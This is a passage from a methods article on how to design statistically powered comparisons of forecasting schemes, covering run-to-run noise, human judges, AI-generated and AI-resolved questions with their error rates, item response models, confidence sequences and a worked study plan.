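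Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to remove this noise without repeated runs. In his example, a model takes a true/false test, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run at the normal setting. Repeated runs could have reduced the original noise, but they can't reduce the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score, from 67% to 75% in another of his examples.

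### Questions where the schemes disagree

Two schemes score the same on any question where they give the same forecast, so the researcher doesn't need that question's outcome. Suppose two schemes give the same forecast on half the questions and differ by ten percentage points on the rest, where one of them always gives the true probability of 50%. Detecting the difference takes about 1,580 questions, but the researcher needs outcomes for only the 790 or so on which the schemes disagree. Checking an outcome by hand took an average of 13 minutes in Bosse and colleagues' study, so skipping the other 790 would save about 170 hours.

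Dropping the questions where the schemes agree saves the work of collecting their outcomes. If those outcomes are already available, dropping the questions adds almost no power.

The estimate also describes only the selected questions. In this example, the better scheme leads by 0.01 on the questions where the schemes disagree and by 0.005 over the whole pool. Someone who would use the scheme on every question should expect the smaller gain. A researcher can estimate that gain by sampling questions with larger gaps more often and weighting the results to compensate. For example, she might resolve every question with a gap of 20 points and a random half of those with a gap of 10, then count each question in that half twice.

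The researcher has to choose the questions before any of them resolve, using a rule set in advance. A large gap between the schemes' forecasts in a single run may be mostly run-to-run noise, so selecting on the average gap over several runs is better. Selection can also concentrate the study on a few topics, such as those where one scheme missed an important news story.

### Human judges

A person who has already forecast a question can't forecast it fresh under the other scheme. The researcher must therefore use different judges for each question under the two schemes, and the gap in scores will partly reflect differences between the judges.

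The simplest design keeps each judge in one arm of the study, but differences in skill between judges then add noise that more questions can't remove. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) studied 241 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. Among the 150 who weren't superforecasters, average Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 on the 0–2 scale, or 0.05 on the 0–1 scale. With that much variation, detecting an improvement of 0.009 on the 0–1 scale would take about 485 judges in each arm, even if every judge answered an unlimited number of questions.

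A study gets much more power when every judge uses both schemes, on different questions. For example, Anna forecasts question 1 with decomposition and question 2 holistically, and Ben does the reverse. Each scheme then gets one forecast from each person and one on each question, so differences in the judges' skill and the questions' difficulty cancel.

Differences in how much each judge benefits from a scheme add error that more questions cannot remove. If the gain from decomposition varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.02, a study with 50 judges has a standard error of at least 0.0028. Detecting a gain of 0.009 requires a standard error of 0.0032 or less, so this variation alone accounts for most of the allowable error. The analysis should therefore estimate the effects of the question, the judge and the scheme together, and let the scheme's effect vary between judges.

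Having each judge use both schemes also risks carry-over, because someone who has practised splitting questions may keep doing it in the holistic arm. Randomising the order balances the effects of practice across the arms but doesn't remove them. If carry-over is likely to be large, each judge should stay in one arm, and the researcher can make the arms as similar as possible. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, predict forecasting skill before any question resolves by using short tests of reasoning and numeracy, choosing each person's next test from their results so far. A researcher could pair judges with similar test scores and put one of each pair in each arm, although this removes only the differences in skill that the tests predict.

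A test with human judges needs about 1,000 hours of work, or 20 hours each from 50 people. This assumes that a decomposed forecast takes no longer than a holistic one, and that human forecasts are no noisier than the AI models' forecasts. If two judges' scores on the same question had a correlation of only 0.5, the standard deviation of the paired difference would be about 0.22 instead of 0.13. Detecting an improvement of 0.009 would then take about 4,700 questions and more than 3,000 hours.

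With a fixed number of hours, it is better to add questions than judges. Two judges per arm on 750 questions take as many hours as one per arm on 1,500, but chance variation in the outcomes averages out less over the smaller set. Extra judges make sense only when good questions are scarce.

### Automated questions and resolution errors

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch showed that AI agents can write forecasting questions in large numbers. They started with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. An AI agent with web access proposed up to seven rough questions from each text, 14,073 in all, and another agent rewrote each one with precise rules for resolving it. Separate agents then rated the questions for quality, clarity and how reliably an AI agent could resolve them. The researchers kept only questions with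 the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of those proposed.

Outside forecasters accepted about 75% of a sample of 149 generated questions, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed. Many questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months. Almost all of those resolved as no, which is one reason lower forecasts tend to score better on the set.

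AI agents also resolved the questions. Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent looked up each answer, and an Opus 4.5 agent looked up the 131 on which they disagreed. To measure the error rate, an expert carefully resolved a random 100 questions and found four mistakes in the agents' answers. Bosse and colleagues treated every error rate as equally likely beforehand, which gives an estimate of (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

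If 5% of answers are flipped from yes to no or from no to yes, an event with a true probability of 0.9 appears to happen with a probability of

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

A scheme that correctly forecasts 90% then gets the same expected Brier score as one that forecasts 82%, and a worse score than one that forecasts 86%. Flipped answers make every probability look closer to 50%, so they favour cautious schemes, and adding questions doesn't remove this bias. Flipped answers distort log scores even more, because a single false yes on a question forecast at 1% adds a penalty of 4.6.

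The 4.9% overstates the rate of flipped answers, because only two of the four mistakes were flips. In the other two, the agents should have annulled the question because the data needed to settle it was unavailable. The same method applied to flips alone gives about 2.9%, with an interval from 0.6% to 7%. At 2.9%, a true 0.9 would be measured as 0.88.

The resolution errors may also lean in one direction. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents wrongly resolved it as no, and Bosse and colleagues explain that such an obscure event can happen without the agents finding any news of it. If most errors are of this kind, they favour the scheme with the lower forecasts. A scheme built on the same model as the resolver might also score better because it makes the same mistakes.

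Checking the 131 disputed questions by hand would take about 28 hours. Checking only those would miss mistakes that all three agents agreed on, so a researcher should also check a random sample of the rest. The checkers shouldn't see the forecasts, or they might favour one scheme when an answer is unclear.

### Item response models

Some questions reveal more about skill than others. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate how much from the answers themselves. In the standard version, a person with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

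1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Bo and colleagues adapted this to forecasting by rounding each forecast to one of six values and modelling the chance of each possible Brier score. In their model, a forecaster's estimated skill depends on a weighted sum of Brier scores, in which events with a higher a count for more.

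The weighting separated the superforecasters from the other forecasters by 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for plain Brier scores. The improvement was much smaller when Bo and colleagues used three years of data to predict 130 people's accuracy in the fourth year. The model's estimates explained 39% of the variation, and past Brier scores explained 37%.

The weights could also give little credit to an oversight scheme that is unusually good at foreseeing change, a skill such schemes should have. The model fitted 22 of the 157 events poorly and gave them low weights on average. These included 13 of the 32 events that broke with the status quo and 7 of the 120 that preserved it.

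These models are also a poor fit for comparing two AI schemes. Each event in Bo and colleagues' data had forecasts from at least 69 people, but two schemes can't supply enough answers to estimate a question's weight. When both schemes answer every question, pairing their answers already removes differences in difficulty.

The models are more useful when different human judges answer different questions. In a simulation with 300 forecasters, estimated skill correlated at 0.97 with true skill when everyone answered every question. The correlation was 0.88 with 80% of the forecasts missing at random, and 0.85 when weaker forecasters skipped more questions.

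### Checking results as questions resolve

Questions resolve over weeks or months, so a researcher will want to check the results along the way. Ordinary significance tests are designed for a single check. A researcher who tests at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result will wrongly find a difference between two equally good schemes about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

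*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) solves this with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each question. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true average difference up to that question. The researcher can check the interval after every question and stop as soon as it excludes zero.

The method is based on a hypothetical gambler who starts with $1 and bets, question by question, that scheme A will outscore scheme B. If A is no better on average, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance that their wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore good evidence that A is better. To test both directions at once, the researcher uses two gamblers, one betting on each scheme, and requires one of them to reach $40.

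The argument holds without any assumptions about how the events or forecasts arise, but only for scores with a limited range, such as the Brier score. The log score needs a cap to meet this condition.

Being able to look at the results at any time makes the interval wider. With 1,550 questions and a standard deviation of 0.13, an ordinary 95% interval extends 0.006 on either side of the estimate. Choe and Ramdas's simplest formula gives one that extends 0.048, which is too wide to detect any plausible gain from decomposition. They prefer a tighter version that needs a computer to solve. An approximate version for large samples, tuned to this number of questions, extends about 0.010. Even with this version, guaranteeing 80% power takes up to 1.9 times as many questions as a single test does.

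A researcher who can fix a few analysis dates in advance can use fewer questions than with a confidence sequence. One standard method requires very strong evidence to stop early, and five equally spaced looks then take only about 3% more questions than a single look. The confidence sequence is better for a study that might later grow, because it stays valid when questions are added after an inconclusive result.

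Choe and Ramdas used their method to compare Las Vegas betting odds with forecasts from the statistics website FiveThirtyEight on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The interval clearly favoured the betting odds only from about the 10,000th game, so it can take that many outcomes to tell two good forecasters apart.

Questions that resolve early are disproportionately yeses, so the researcher should count each question only at its scheduled deadline. Related questions cause another problem, because the interval measures the average advantage given everything known just before each outcome is counted. If a ceasefire in November settles ten December questions, the differences between the schemes on those questions are nearly certain before they are counted, yet they would show up in the interval as a real advantage for whichever scheme they favour. Counting each cluster of related questions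 as a single observation, after its last deadline, avoids most of this.

### A worked study plan

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI scheme that decomposes questions is worth paying for. The inputs in this example are made up, though the noise matches that in Bosse and colleagues' test.

The smallest difference of interest depends on the decision the forecast informs. For the manager who faces possible losses of $10,000, a Brier improvement of 0.01 is worth $50 per decision. If a decomposed forecast costs $50 more than a holistic one, the study should be able to detect an improvement of 0.01.

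A pilot then measures the noise. The researcher runs both schemes five times on 120 questions with short deadlines, in 40 clusters of three. Suppose each scheme's score has a run-to-run variance of 0.005, and ω², the variance that repeats can't remove, is 0.006. With five runs each, the variance of the paired difference is

0.006 + 0.005/5 + 0.005/5 = 0.008.

The pilot also shows a correlation of 0.2 between these differences within a cluster, which multiplies the number of questions needed by 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4.

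| Step | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent questions, one look | 7.85 × 0.008/0.01² | 630 |
| Clusters of three | × 1.4 | 880 |
| Confidence sequence | × 1.9 | 1,680 |
| Allowance for annulling 4% | ÷ 0.96 | 1,750 |

With one run per scheme, the confidence sequence would need about 2,900 questions, compared with 1,680 with five runs. Writing 1,750 questions takes about 2,900 seeds at the rate Bosse and colleagues achieved. Both schemes use the same pooled research. The researcher hand-checks the roughly 150 outcomes on which the resolving agents are likely to disagree and a random 100 of the others, which takes about 55 hours in total.

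The researcher also sets the stopping rule in advance. Once a month, she adds the clusters whose last deadline has passed and recalculates the confidence sequence. She stops if the interval excludes zero, or if it lies entirely below 0.01, since the gain would then be too small to be worthwhile. Otherwise she stops when all the questions have resolved. By then the interval extends about 0.008 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out a gain of 0.01.

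If the true improvement were 0.02, the study would typically stop after about 320 questions. If it were exactly 0.01, the study would typically stop after about 1,050, more than the 880 that a single test needs. The monthly looks save time only if the improvement is well above the minimum and the questions have spread-out deadlines, rather than all resolving on 31 December.

The pilot variance is the least reliable number in the plan. Even under ideal conditions, 120 questions can estimate a variance only to within about 25%. If the true variance were 30% higher than the pilot estimate, the power would fall from 80% to about two-thirds. The researcher can get an early warning, before any question resolves, by comparing the gaps between the schemes' forecasts in the full study with those in the pilot. If the gaps are much larger in the full study, she should write more questions.

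The researcher could also score forecasts on questions with later deadlines against a crowd forecast, but she should report this provisional result separately because the crowd may be biased. Running the plan with human judges, one per scheme on each question, would take at least 1,120 hours at 20 minutes a forecast. It would probably take more, because their forecasts would probably be noisier than the averaged AI ones.
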